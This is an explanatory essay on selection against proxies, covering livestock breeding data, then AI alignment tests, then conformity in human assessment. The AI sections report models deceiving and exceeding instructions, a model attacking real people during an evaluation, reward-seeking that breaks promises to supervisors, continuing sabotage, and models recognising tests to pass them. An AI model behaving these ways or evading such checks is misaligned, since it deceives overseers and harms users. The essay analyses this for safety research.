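A trait such as growth depends on many genes. A pig that reaches the top 10% despite a poor variant of one gene usually has good variants of others, just as an admitted student with a poor school grade usually has a good test score. Among the pigs selected as parents, good variants of some genes therefore tend to occur with poor variants of others. Their effects partly cancel out, so the offspring differ less from one another. The British geneticist Michael Bulmer described this effect in 1971.

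Recombination, the reshuffling of genes when animals produce eggs and sperm, works against these associations. In the standard model, with very many genes of small effect,

next genetic variance = ½ × V × (1 − k·h²) + ½ × V₀

where V is the present genetic variance, V₀ the variance before selection began, h² the present heritability, and k the fraction by which selection cuts the variance of the parents' scores. For the top 10%, k is 0.83. A heritability of 0.40 then falls to 0.36 in one generation and settles at about 0.34 within a few more. If the breeder stops selecting, half of the missing variance returns in each generation.

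Simulated herds behave similarly. In Misztal and Gowane (2025), *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity*, heritability fell from 0.40 to 0.33 over six generations, most likely because of the Bulmer effect. Breeders can plan for this loss. In *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens*, Wolc, Zhao and colleagues (2015) started with an accuracy of 0.7 for their genetic predictions and expected it to settle between 0.58 and 0.60.

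The same process changes how traits are correlated. When a breeder selects on two traits at once, an animal that is weak in one must be strong in the other to be chosen, so the genetic correlation between the traits shifts in the negative direction among the chosen parents.

### Genes that trade one trait for another

*Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* (Weller, Gershoni and Ezra, 2022) restates another reason to expect worsening correlations, which the British geneticist Douglas Falconer gave in 1960. When breeders select for two traits, gene variants that improve both spread fastest. Once every animal has those variants, they no longer cause differences between animals, and the remaining differences come increasingly from variants that improve one trait at the expense of the other.

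Suppose half of the genetic variance in each of two traits comes from genes whose better variant improves both, and half comes from equally strong genes that improve one trait and harm the other. The genetic correlation between the traits is 0. As selection makes the helpful variants more common, the first group of genes eventually contributes half as much variance as before, and the correlation falls to −0.33. When every animal has those variants, it is −1. A breeder who values both traits equally then has nothing left to select, because the genes that still vary raise one trait as much as they lower the other.

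Recombination can't undo this loss because it can't restore a variant that has disappeared from the herd. Ghiasi and Ghavi Hossein-Zadeh (2026), in *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures*, simulated 50 generations of selection for milk and fertility. When they used only variants that improve milk and harm fertility, the correlation between the two traits went from −0.60 to −0.93. They had sorted the variants beforehand and drawn their effect sizes at random, so the result illustrates the argument but is weak evidence of how fast real herds change.

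Correlations can also worsen because animals have a limited supply of energy. A cow's feed has to support milk, body fat, pregnancy and disease resistance. At modest yields there may be enough for everything, but as selection raises milk yield, less is left for the rest. Misztal and Gowane suggest that this explains why correlations between production traits and fitness traits, such as fertility and survival, can change quickly, since they would expect ordinary changes in gene frequencies to act slowly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this would be an extremal failure, because selection has moved the herd into a range where the old relationship no longer holds.

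### A pig line under genomic selection

In genomic selection, breeders estimate an animal's genetic merit from thousands of DNA markers. They can choose parents at a younger age and with greater accuracy, which speeds up any side effects as well as the gains. Hidalgo, Tsuruta and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in genetic parameters for fitness and growth traits in pigs*, studied one commercial line over ten years, with about 150,000 growth records and more than 21,000 records of fitness traits. The company was selecting for both growth and prolificacy, the trait linked to the number of offspring. Hidalgo and colleagues made each estimate with and without the DNA data:

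| | 2009–2011 | 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability of growth, with DNA data | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Heritability of growth, pedigree only | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Genetic correlation of growth and prolificacy, with DNA data | −0.31 | −0.58 |
| Genetic correlation of growth and prolificacy, pedigree only | −0.28 | −0.73 |

Misztal and Gowane say the correlation became 50% more antagonistic. The original estimates with DNA data show a larger change, 56% to 87%, when either growth trait is paired with prolificacy or with one measure of litter survival. The correlation between growth and another measure of litter survival stayed roughly the same.

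The Bulmer effect probably accounts for only part of the fall in heritability. In the standard model it can remove at most half of the genetic variance, which would lower a heritability of 0.35 to about 0.21. Non-genetic variance also increased, possibly because measurements tend to spread out as their average rises.

The correlation between growth and fertility became more negative mainly because the genetic variance shrank. A correlation is the covariance of two traits divided by the product of their standard deviations, and in the analysis with DNA data the genetic covariance stayed about the same. The existing trade-off between the traits therefore accounted for a larger share of the remaining inherited differences. The worsening correlation doesn't necessarily mean that growth had begun to reduce fertility more.

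A stronger genetic conflict between two traits makes it harder to improve both. In an example that Hidalgo and colleagues cite, progress was five times slower with a genetic correlation of −0.80 than with a correlation of 0. By the same reasoning, going from −0.31 to −0.58 would slow progress by about 39% if nothing else changed. But the pigs' growth and prolificacy kept improving without slowing, perhaps because the growing amount of DNA data made selection more accurate.

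Not all populations have followed this pattern. In one line of broiler chickens, heritabilities fell over time but genetic correlations did not change much (American Society of Animal Science [ASAS], 2024).

### When thin cows stopped lasting longer

In the early 1990s, American dairy breeders wanted bulls whose daughters would stay in the herd for a long time. This trait, called productive life, is the time a cow spends giving milk before the farmer removes her from the herd. Its heritability is below 0.10, and a young bull's daughters take years to show it, so breeders looked for traits they could measure earlier.

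In *Use of Linear Type and Production Data* (1998), Weigel, Lawlor and colleagues analysed 125,887 Holstein cows born before 1983. Productive life had a genetic correlation of +0.43 with milk yield and +0.41 with dairy form, a score that is higher for thinner cows. From July 1994, the US Department of Agriculture and the Holstein Association used these and other traits to improve their predictions for young bulls.

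Tsuruta, Misztal and Lawlor (2004), in *Genetic correlations among production, body size, udder, and productive life traits*, examined 25,280 Wisconsin Holsteins born between 1979 and 1993. Over those 15 years, the genetic correlations of productive life with milk, fat, protein and body size fell to zero or became negative, while its correlation with udder shape remained positive. Heritabilities did not change significantly, so the Bulmer effect probably does not explain the changes.

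Thinness is the clearest case. Misztal and Gowane, citing the 2004 study, report that its genetic correlation with productive life went from positive to negative. When cows gave less milk, fat cows were those that put energy into their own bodies instead of into milk. As yields rose, cows began to use more energy in mid-lactation than they took in, and they needed body fat to make up the difference. Breeders who kept selecting thin cows to lengthen productive life would by then have been shortening it.

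Later data from the same breed also show weaker correlations. *Productive Life Including All Lactations and Longer Lactations with Diminishing Credits* (VanRaden, Dematawewa and colleagues, 2006) reports a correlation of 0.07 between bulls' genetic evaluations for protein yield and productive life, compared with an estimate of 0.46 from 1993. A study cited by Hidalgo and colleagues found that the genetic correlation between survival and milk yield in Australian Holsteins fell from 0.45 in 1993–94 to −0.15 in 2009–10.

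The strongest objection is that productive life depends on farmers as well as cows. Farmers tend to keep cows that give a lot of milk, which by itself links yield to a long productive life. If farmers changed their reasons for removing cows, the correlation could fall without any change in the cows' biology. *Why Do Cows Leave Earlier* (2019), from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), reports that farmers did change how long they kept cows, from 34.4 months for Holsteins born in 1975 to 28.4 months for those born in 2016, although the later cows were genetically capable of staying longer.

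Part of the apparent decline may have come from an outdated definition of productive life. The official version counted at most 305 days of milking after each calving, but by the late 1990s many cows gave milk for longer. When *Changing Definition of Productive Life in US Holsteins* (2005) raised the limit to 999 days, the genetic correlation with milk yield went from −0.11 to +0.14 in the same cows. However, even +0.14 is far below the earlier +0.43.

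Range restriction could also mislead anyone who looked only at popular bulls. VanRaden and Wiggans found almost no correlation between yield and productive life among bulls in active use, but a positive one among all bulls born since 1980. The 2004 study used cows' records, so range restriction is unlikely to explain its results. The fall in the correlation with yield is well supported, but the energy explanation is less certain.

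### Working with old estimates

The 2004 study concluded that breeders need to re-estimate genetic correlations periodically to predict productive life from other traits. Doing so with DNA data is slow. Misztal and Gowane mention an analysis of 39,000 genotyped animals that took several months, and breeding companies often have more than 200,000 per line. They developed a faster method, which compares predictions from earlier generations with the traits of the latest one. In *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection* (Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2026), the method took under an hour on 300,000 simulated animals.

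In both papers, the researchers programmed the genetic correlation between the simulated fitness trait and production to worsen in every generation. The simulations show that the method can detect such a change, but they are not evidence that it happens in real herds. A study of growth in real broiler chickens had assumed a heritability of 0.30, based on earlier work. Misztal and Gowane's method gave 0.14, and the breeding company now uses 0.13. A breeder who used the old figure when selecting chickens on their own growth would expect more than twice the gain that selection could deliver.

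### Choosing hens by the cage

A hen's own egg record leaves out her effect on her neighbours. Hens in shared cages compete for feed and peck one another, sometimes to death. Suppose a domineering hen lays 20 more eggs a year than average but causes each of her eight cage mates to lay 5 fewer. A breeder who ranks hens by their own egg counts will keep her, although her cage produces 20 fewer eggs in total. If her daughters inherit her behaviour, the next generation's cages will contain more hens like her.

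The American geneticist William Muir tested an alternative in an experiment published in 1996. He housed related hens together and kept or rejected whole cages based on their combined results. Within a few generations, annual mortality in the cages fell from 68% to about 9%, and the hens laid more eggs. Housing relatives together matters because a cage's results then reflect genes that its hens share, which the breeder can pass on.

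The individual record was a poor measure from the start for a breeder whose goal was the output of the whole flock. The problem also occurs in pigs. *Prediction of genetic merit for growth rate in pigs using animal models* (Poulsen, Ask and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which a pig's growth depended partly on the genes of the other pigs in its group.

### Losing genetic diversity

Breeders need far fewer males than females, so a very large herd can descend from a handful of sires. Geneticists describe the result by the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity at the same rate:

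effective size = 4 × males × females / (males + females)

In the simulations by Gowane and colleagues, 13 males and 50,000 females give an effective population size of 52. With only 2,500 females it would still be nearly 52, because the small number of males limits it. A population of this effective size loses about 1% of its genetic variance per generation by chance alone, or about 18% over 20 generations. Unlike variance lost to the Bulmer effect, this variance doesn't return when selection stops. Breeders can restore it only by bringing in other animals or waiting for new mutations.

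Selection by score can speed up the loss, since relatives tend to have similar genetic merit and the top of a ranking may come from a few families. Wolc and colleagues split a commercial line of laying hens in two and, for three years, selected one part by DNA markers and the other by conventional methods. They used the same index for both, a weighted sum of 16 traits. The marker-selected birds did better on most of the traits, but they also had more inbreeding per year, although the researchers had designed both programmes to produce the same amount.

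Less genetic diversity also leaves breeders with fewer options if they later want different traits. A gene variant that doesn't improve today's selection index may help with a future disease or a hotter climate, but only if some animals still carry it.

### Repairing fertility and survival

Dairy breeders respond to these warnings by pointing out that they can add neglected traits to the selection index. Some of these traits had clearly worsened. Oltenacu reports that in Holsteins in the northeastern United States, average milk yield rose from about 5,000 to 11,000 kg, while the share of cows still alive at 48 months fell from 80% in 1957 to 60% in 2002. The interval between calvings lengthened by almost two months in the last 15 years of that period.

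Israel added fertility to its national breeding index in 2000. Weller and colleagues measured it by conception status, which is 100 divided by the number of inseminations a cow needs to become pregnant. Israeli vets check nearly all inseminated cows for pregnancy, so the records are less distorted than usual by farmers removing poor milkers early. Average genetic merit for conception status fell about 1.1 points between cows born in 1981 and those born in 2000. It then rose 2.9 points by 2018, while genetic merit for protein and fat yield kept rising.

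The cows' actual fertility did not recover. Average conception status fell from 55.6 for cows born in 1983 to 46.5 for those born in 2018. If the genetic estimates are right, changes in feeding, management or other conditions more than offset the genetic improvement. But breeders choose bulls using much the same kind of calculation that produces these estimates, so the estimates are not an independent check on the breeders' success.

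The Israeli data are also the best evidence here against Falconer's prediction. Over about 30 years, heritabilities stayed the same or rose, and the genetic correlation between conception and protein yield stayed between −0.37 and −0.38. Weller and colleagues see no sign that progress is about to stop. But Israel began genomic selection only in 2015, and the analysis ended with cows born in 2016. Fertility also entered the index late and has a heritability of only about 0.05, so simultaneous selection on both traits was weak for much of the period. The results show that decades of conventional selection need not worsen a correlation, but don't rule out a faster change like the one in the pigs.

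In the United States, both production and survival have improved. Holsteins born in 2020 had higher genetic merit than those born in 2015, by 1,504 pounds for milk and 4.62 months for productive life, according to CDCB's *2025 Base Change Resources* (2025). In a similar USDA comparison for 1995–2000, the genetic gain in productive life was only about 0.6 months, although the trait's definition has since changed. The improvement also extends beyond Holsteins. Norman's *Genetic Base Change April 2020* (2020) counted favourable genetic changes in 81 of 102 combinations of breed and trait and unfavourable ones in 18.

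The actual productive life of Holsteins rose by 1.39 months between the 2015 and 2020 cows, less than a third of the estimated genetic gain. Actual milk yield also rose, so breeders can improve two traits together even if those traits have conflicted in the past. They are more likely to succeed if they record the traits they want to improve. eXtension's *Genetic Improvement of Dairy Cow Longevity* notes that body shape explains only a modest part of the differences in cow survival, and recommends selecting directly for longevity, fertility and health.

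## AI models chosen by alignment tests

AI models fall between farm animals, which cannot respond to the measure, and job applicants, who can. Developers use alignment tests to help decide which models to release. Many of these tests give a model a staged task in which it could lie, cheat or exceed its instructions. Developers want a model that behaves as they intend once people are using it.

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially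 at working without human help. So a developer will sometimes give up a more capable model because of its test results. The case can't show how well such tests work, though, because a misaligned model that passed would look like any other release.

### Checking with a test and training on it

Suppose a developer has 100 models, and 20 of them are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what the developer intends. If 95% of the aligned models and 20% of the misaligned ones pass an alignment test, then 76 aligned models and 4 misaligned ones pass. If the developer discards the rest, 5% of the models it keeps are misaligned. The correlation between passing and being aligned is 0.75, which is far higher than the correlation between any hiring test and job performance.

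The 20 models that failed were expensive to make, so the developer may prefer to train them further until they pass. If this training changes their behavior in the test but not their goals, all 100 models will pass, 20 will still be misaligned, and the test will no longer distinguish those 20 from the rest.

| What the developer does | Models kept | Misaligned | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
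| Keeps everything | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Discards the failures | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Retrains the failures, aims unchanged | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Retrains the failures, half of the misaligned ones truly corrected | 100 | 12 | 12% |

To do as well as discarding, retraining would have to correct 15 of the 16 misaligned failures.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) makes the same argument with more pessimistic numbers. In its example, 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce an aligned one, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas at random and discards every model that fails, the first to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If failing the test counts against the model during training, the chance is probably about 10%, because a misaligned model needs only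 a small change to pass.

In his analogy, Alice and Bob each want to give £1 million to a French speaker, and they both use translating a sentence as the test. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate it. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by gets a chatbot to translate it.

The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgement about what training would do. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, a developer that only discards models faces regressional error, which arises because any test is imperfect. A developer that trains on the test risks causal failure, because training directly changes the behaviour the test measures.

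Discarding models that fail the test is expensive, because only 18% pass in MacDermott's example and the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one it could use. Real developers also choose each new attempt based on what failed, rather than drawing ideas at random, so the test begins to shape the models. MacDermott accepts this but considers the effect much weaker than that of training on the test directly.

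A comment under MacDermott's post raises the more damaging problem that the ideas probably succeed or fail together. If alignment is equally likely to be easy, with 19% of ideas working, or hard, with 1% working, the average is still 10%. But a developer that keeps going until a model passes now ends up with an aligned one only 38% of the time, because it eventually gets a pass in the hard case too, and that pass is usually false. Repeated failures make the hard case more likely, so if ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that the eleventh is aligned is only about 25%.

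### When training on a test can still pay

A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* (2025), rejects the rule that developers should never train on a test. Its argument uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

In the 100-model example, the odds that a model is aligned are 4 to 1 before the test. Passing the test multiplies them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which gives 19 to 1. Training on the test may reduce that multiplier to 1, but it may also raise the odds before the test. If training made more than 95% of models aligned, the developer would do better than by discarding the models that fail, even though the test could no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones.

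This is most plausible early in training. A model still too weak to fake a pass can score well only by acquiring the behaviour being tested, and it may keep that behaviour as it becomes more capable. The reply compares this to raising children, since cultural tests of character that work on children often fail on adults. But a badly chosen test can lower the odds. If models score well by confessing few mistakes, a mostly honest model with small flaws will do worse than one that never admits any.

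Neither post reports an experiment, and both leave open how often training on a test changes a model's aims as well as its test behaviour. The answer could differ between a test of simple honesty in a small model and a staged sabotage task in a very capable one.

### A simulated population of models

Developers usually build new models partly from old ones, reusing their data, their design or the trained model itself. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats this as evolution. Each simulated model is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has an alignment signal, which is how much it helps the model's test score, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative, even if nothing in the model intends to deceive.

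The models take a test, and their scores determine which of them become parents:

chance of becoming a parent ∝ exp(β × test score)

A larger β means stronger selection. The offspring copy their parent's beliefs, and in some versions random mutations replace a few of them.

In the simplest version, signal and value follow normal distributions centred on 0, with a correlation of ρ, which plays the part of validity. The share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is then

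initial deceptive share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This comes to 25% when ρ is 0, 17% when it is 0.5, 10% when it is 0.8, and nothing when it is 1.

With ρ at 0, selection raised the deceptive share from 25% to about 35%, but the average true value stayed close to zero. Half of all beliefs are harmful at the start, and at this ρ the test removes good and harmful beliefs equally. The deceptive share rose because selection removed most of the beliefs with poor signals, so more of the remaining harm came from beliefs that looked good. The final true value increased with ρ, as the gain formula for hiring predicts, and reached 0.40 when ρ was 1.

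Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters: a benign one with high signal and high value, a neutral one with low signal and low value, and a deceptive one with high signal and negative value. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. When it supplied 50%, they made up 55%.

The jump from 10% to 32% overstates the effect of selection, because the 10% counts only one cluster, while the 32% counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value. Many of those beliefs come from the neutral cluster, whose average value is barely above zero. Suppose the other two clusters are equally common, and signal and value are unrelated within each cluster. About 24% of all beliefs are deceptive before selection if the clusters have an SD of 0.5, and 26% if they have an SD of 1. On those assumptions, selection raised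 the share by less than 10 percentage points. The final models also did more good than harm on average until the deceptive cluster reached about 30%.

The strength of selection, β, made little difference in the simplest version, where the final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21%. Without mutation, selection can only act on beliefs present at the start, and the descendants of a few models eventually take over. Stronger selection mostly makes this happen faster. Mutation gave selection new beliefs to act on, and at the strongest setting it raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. The average true value was −0.08, compared with −0.06 under weak selection. A higher score without a higher true value is consistent with Goodhart's law, though the loss of value was small.

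Eicher also tried two remedies. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and true value fell by 0.06. Steadily improving evaluators' ability to tell value from signal reduced the deceptive share by 4 percentage points but lowered test scores somewhat. Combining both remedies with mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 9 points and raising true value by 0.12 without lowering scores. However, Eicher compared each change only with the baseline and did not test them in pairs, so the new questions may have contributed nothing to the combined result. The benefit of better evaluators is also partly built into the simulation, which represents their improvement as a rising correlation between signal and value.

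The simulated beliefs, like cattle, cannot react to the test. They act independently and their effects add up, so a belief such as "this is probably a test" cannot change the effects of the others. Real models, however, can write that they are probably being tested and then act on that belief.

### Models that recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested four models in the role of research assistants inside an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The tasks offered chances to sabotage safety research, and the study found no case of sabotage. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and 36.3% when it reasoned first. The figures for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%.

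More realistic tests reduce this suspicion. The researchers copied the tools and working patterns of a real coding assistant, and the models then mentioned tests less often than in a standard set-up. When given two records of ordinary coding tasks, one from a test and one from real use, the models could barely tell which was which, and the best was right 62% of the time. They still tended to recognise the sabotage tasks as tests. Few people ask a model to make another model less inclined to protect itself, so the request alone is a clue that the task is a test.

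A clue of that kind does not necessarily invalidate the test. Souly and colleagues point out that a model given the same unusual task in real use would probably be just as suspicious, so its test behaviour would still be a fair guide. The test becomes misleading when something about its setting reveals that it is a test, such as tool results that look fake.

A model can also suspect it is being tested without mentioning it, so counts based on what models write may be too low. Monitors, which are often AI models themselves, read a system's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring work are weakening.

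How much a model's suspicion that it is being tested lowers a test's validity depends on how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and there is little evidence on this. Anthropic examined internal signals in Mythos 5.2 during Anthropic's own audits and found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the records, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, the awareness changed behaviour.

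A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse, although one would expect it to behave better. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Yet it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. A developer that excused such behaviour would ignore some of the most useful failures it has observed.

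Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested in this way, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. Better training would produce the improvement, but so would greater awareness of being tested.

Selection can make the problem worse even if no model learns from its test. Suppose that, in the 100-model example, half of the 20 misaligned models recognise every test and always pass, while the other half pass 20% of the time as before. Twelve misaligned models then pass, ten of which recognise tests, and misaligned models make up 14% of those kept instead of 5%. By discarding eight misaligned models that don't recognise tests, the developer has unintentionally raised the share of misaligned models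 that do from 50% to 83%. Employers get a similar result when applicants who fake take more than their share of the jobs.

### What training selects for

Selection happens during training as well as between finished models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviors more likely. The developer is in effect selecting among tendencies within one model, over a very large number of attempts. The grader's score is the proxy objective, and the model may come to pursue that score, or something correlated with it, instead of what the developer wanted.

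In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described the extreme possibility, which they called deceptive alignment, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A model with aims of its own would behave perfectly during training and testing so that its developers would not change it, then behave very differently after release. At the time this was a theoretical argument.

A less extreme version can now be tested experimentally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Asking a model to choose between the grader and its developers doesn't help much, since capable models may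 treat the question as a test and give the answer that looks best.

The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Any difference in their behavior had to come from what they had learned about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership prefers.

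The models were saved copies from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later models also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more on trivial matters such as quotation mark style. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, which is hard to explain by a general rise in obedience or in how well the model absorbs documents.

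In a separate check, the team compared the ordinary version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the cheating one. This suggests that the method detects the trait, and that rewarding one kind of cheating makes a model give more weight to graders in general.

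Højmark and colleagues give a reason to expect heavy training to produce models that work out what a grader rewards. A trick that fools one grader works only on that grader, whereas this general strategy helps on nearly every task, and its advantage grows as the tasks become more varied. Adding tasks is the usual fix for a model that has learned something too narrow, but it might not help here.

The findings come from only one training run of a model that had not gone through the safety training developers apply before release, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The promise task compares only two stages. The beliefs were artificial. In the early model, both sets of documents made promise-breaking rarer, probably by drawing attention to honesty.

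Even so, they matter to the choice between discarding models that fail and retraining them. If a reward-seeking model fails an alignment test and the developer trains it on that test, the model may learn only that this grader rewards honesty. It would then pass with its aims unchanged, which is the assumption behind the 20% in the 100-model example. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from 2025 that alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

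A reward-seeking model need not be dangerous in every setting. One that values approval for its own sake will keep behaving well as long as it believes a competent monitor is checking its work, so its test results may be a good guide to its behavior in closely supervised jobs, but not where supervision is absent or easy to fool. A model that seeks approval only to protect some other aim has no reason to continue once its supervisors can no longer affect that aim. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because both models follow the grader as long as its judgment affects what they want.

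### Few candidates, closely related

Livestock breeders choose among thousands of animals, and AI developers can keep the best of thousands of sampled answers. But a developer deciding which model to release may have only three candidates, all derived from the same base model. Selecting among so few similar models seems unlikely to stop an alignment test from predicting how aligned a model is.

The objection is right about the release decision. Choosing the highest-scoring of three candidates on a test with a validity of 0.5 gains 0.42 SD in the goal. Related models differ less from one another, which weakens selection further. If the candidates' differences in the goal are half as large and the test's errors stay the same size, the gain drops to 0.12 SD on the original scale. With so few candidates, extreme errors are unlikely to dominate the choice, but the test can't improve the result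 much either. If the base model has a fault, all three candidates probably share it, and choosing between them cannot remove it.

But a release decision comes at the end of a long series of choices. Developers may use test scores to decide which saved copy of a model to continue with, which data to add and which training method to keep. Reinforcement learning applies far more selection pressure than all of these. If a developer used a test only for the final decision, it would be like Alice's translation question. But if similar tests shaped the earlier choices, the three finalists have already been through something close to the final test many times.

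An error can also do more harm when there are few models. An employer who hires 100 people using a test with a 5% failure rate gets about five bad workers. A developer that uses an equally reliable test to choose a single model has a 5% chance of giving every user a misaligned one.

Eicher's simulation also applies less well to small populations, where chance and the starting point affect the outcome more. It fits an industry in which many developers borrow data and designs from one another better than it fits a single company's releases.

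### Many tests at once

No developer relies on one test, and a misaligned model that passes one may fail another. According to the discussion of MacDermott's post, combining several decent, independent tests could be as good as one excellent test. The gain depends on whether the tests' errors are independent. The table shows the share of misaligned models among those that pass every test, if each test on its own works as in the 100-model example.

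| Number of tests | Separate mistakes | Two of the 20 misaligned models pass everything | The same models slip through every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 3.1% | 5.0% |

In the middle column, two misaligned models recognise any test, and the other 18 pass only by luck. The second test removes most of the lucky ones. Later tests don't remove the two that recognise them, and by the fifth test the misaligned share of the remaining models has started to rise because aligned models keep failing by accident.

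Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, from flattery to resisting shutdown. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the models' averages ranged from 2.92 to 4.66. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on the others. The exception was self-preservation, where models with higher scores tended to be less aligned overall.

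If alignment is largely a single trait, a test of one behaviour also gives evidence about the others, and a developer needn't test everything. But the scenarios share a method. Most are simulated conversations that reviewers and an AI judge assess by written criteria, so a model that was good at spotting such scenarios, or at pleasing such a judge, would also score well across behaviours. The judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.84, but the judge and the people agreed poorly about which failings they had seen. The top model in this comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the possibility of a test in up to 36% of AISI's cases. That doesn't show that it ranked first because it recognised tests, and a correlation across 24 models can't settle whether the scores reflect alignment or skill at the tests.

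Tests that use different methods are more likely to have independent errors. In another round of testing, UK AISI again found no model that began to sabotage research unprompted. When the researchers instead placed models in the middle of sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Only the second test distinguished these models, so a developer would have learned much less from running ten versions of the first.

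All of these calculations assume that the developer knows how many misaligned models its tests let through, but in practice it has no list of misaligned models to check against. *Calibrating alignment evals* notes that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends on whether the test catches 60% or 99% of misaligned behaviour. The post proposes planting known faults in models and counting how many the test finds. This would measure the detection rate only for the kinds of faults developers think to plant. A fault that has survived several rounds of testing and retraining is likely to be harder to find than a newly planted one.

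## Conformity: how one assessment can make a population alike

AI models built from the same base model tend to share its faults, however carefully a developer chooses between them. People start out more varied, but many critics of testing worry that a single assessment will make them more alike too. They may have any of several effects in mind: selection may leave a narrower range of people, candidates may learn to present themselves in the same way, the test itself may reward fitting in, or many employers may rely on the same assessor and so favour the same people. Each would produce conformity, which is likeness among the people selected, in their traits or in how they present themselves. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

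### How much narrower the selected group is

In the running example, hiring the top-scoring 10% of applicants leaves only 17% of the variance in scores but 79% of the variance in work.

The same calculation works for any trait, if the trait and the scores follow normal distributions:

share of variance left = 1 − k × (correlation of the trait with the score)²

Here k is the fraction by which selection cuts the variance of the scores, 0.83 for the top 10% and 0.90 for the top 1%.

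| Trait | Correlation with the score | Variance left, top 10% | Variance left, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the test | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Weakly related | 0.30 | 93% | 92% |
| Quality of work | 0.50 | 79% | 77% |
| Error in the score | 0.87 | 38% | 32% |
| The score itself | 1 | 17% | 10% |

Selecting ten times harder hardly changes how much the hires vary in the quality of their work, but they are much more alike in the error that helped them score highly. This similarity disappears once they start work if the error was luck on the day, but if it was a lasting skill at taking tests, the employer has hired people who share a trait it wasn't looking for. On average, they are 1.52 SD above the other applicants' mean on that trait and only 0.88 SD above it in the quality of their work.

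Less variety in the goal itself is mostly what the employer is paying for, since the test removes more bad workers than good ones.

### Candidates who present themselves alike

Candidates can look more similar than they are if they all try to impress the same assessor. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them stressed their analytical side and played down intuition and feeling, because they believed that an AI would value analysis more.

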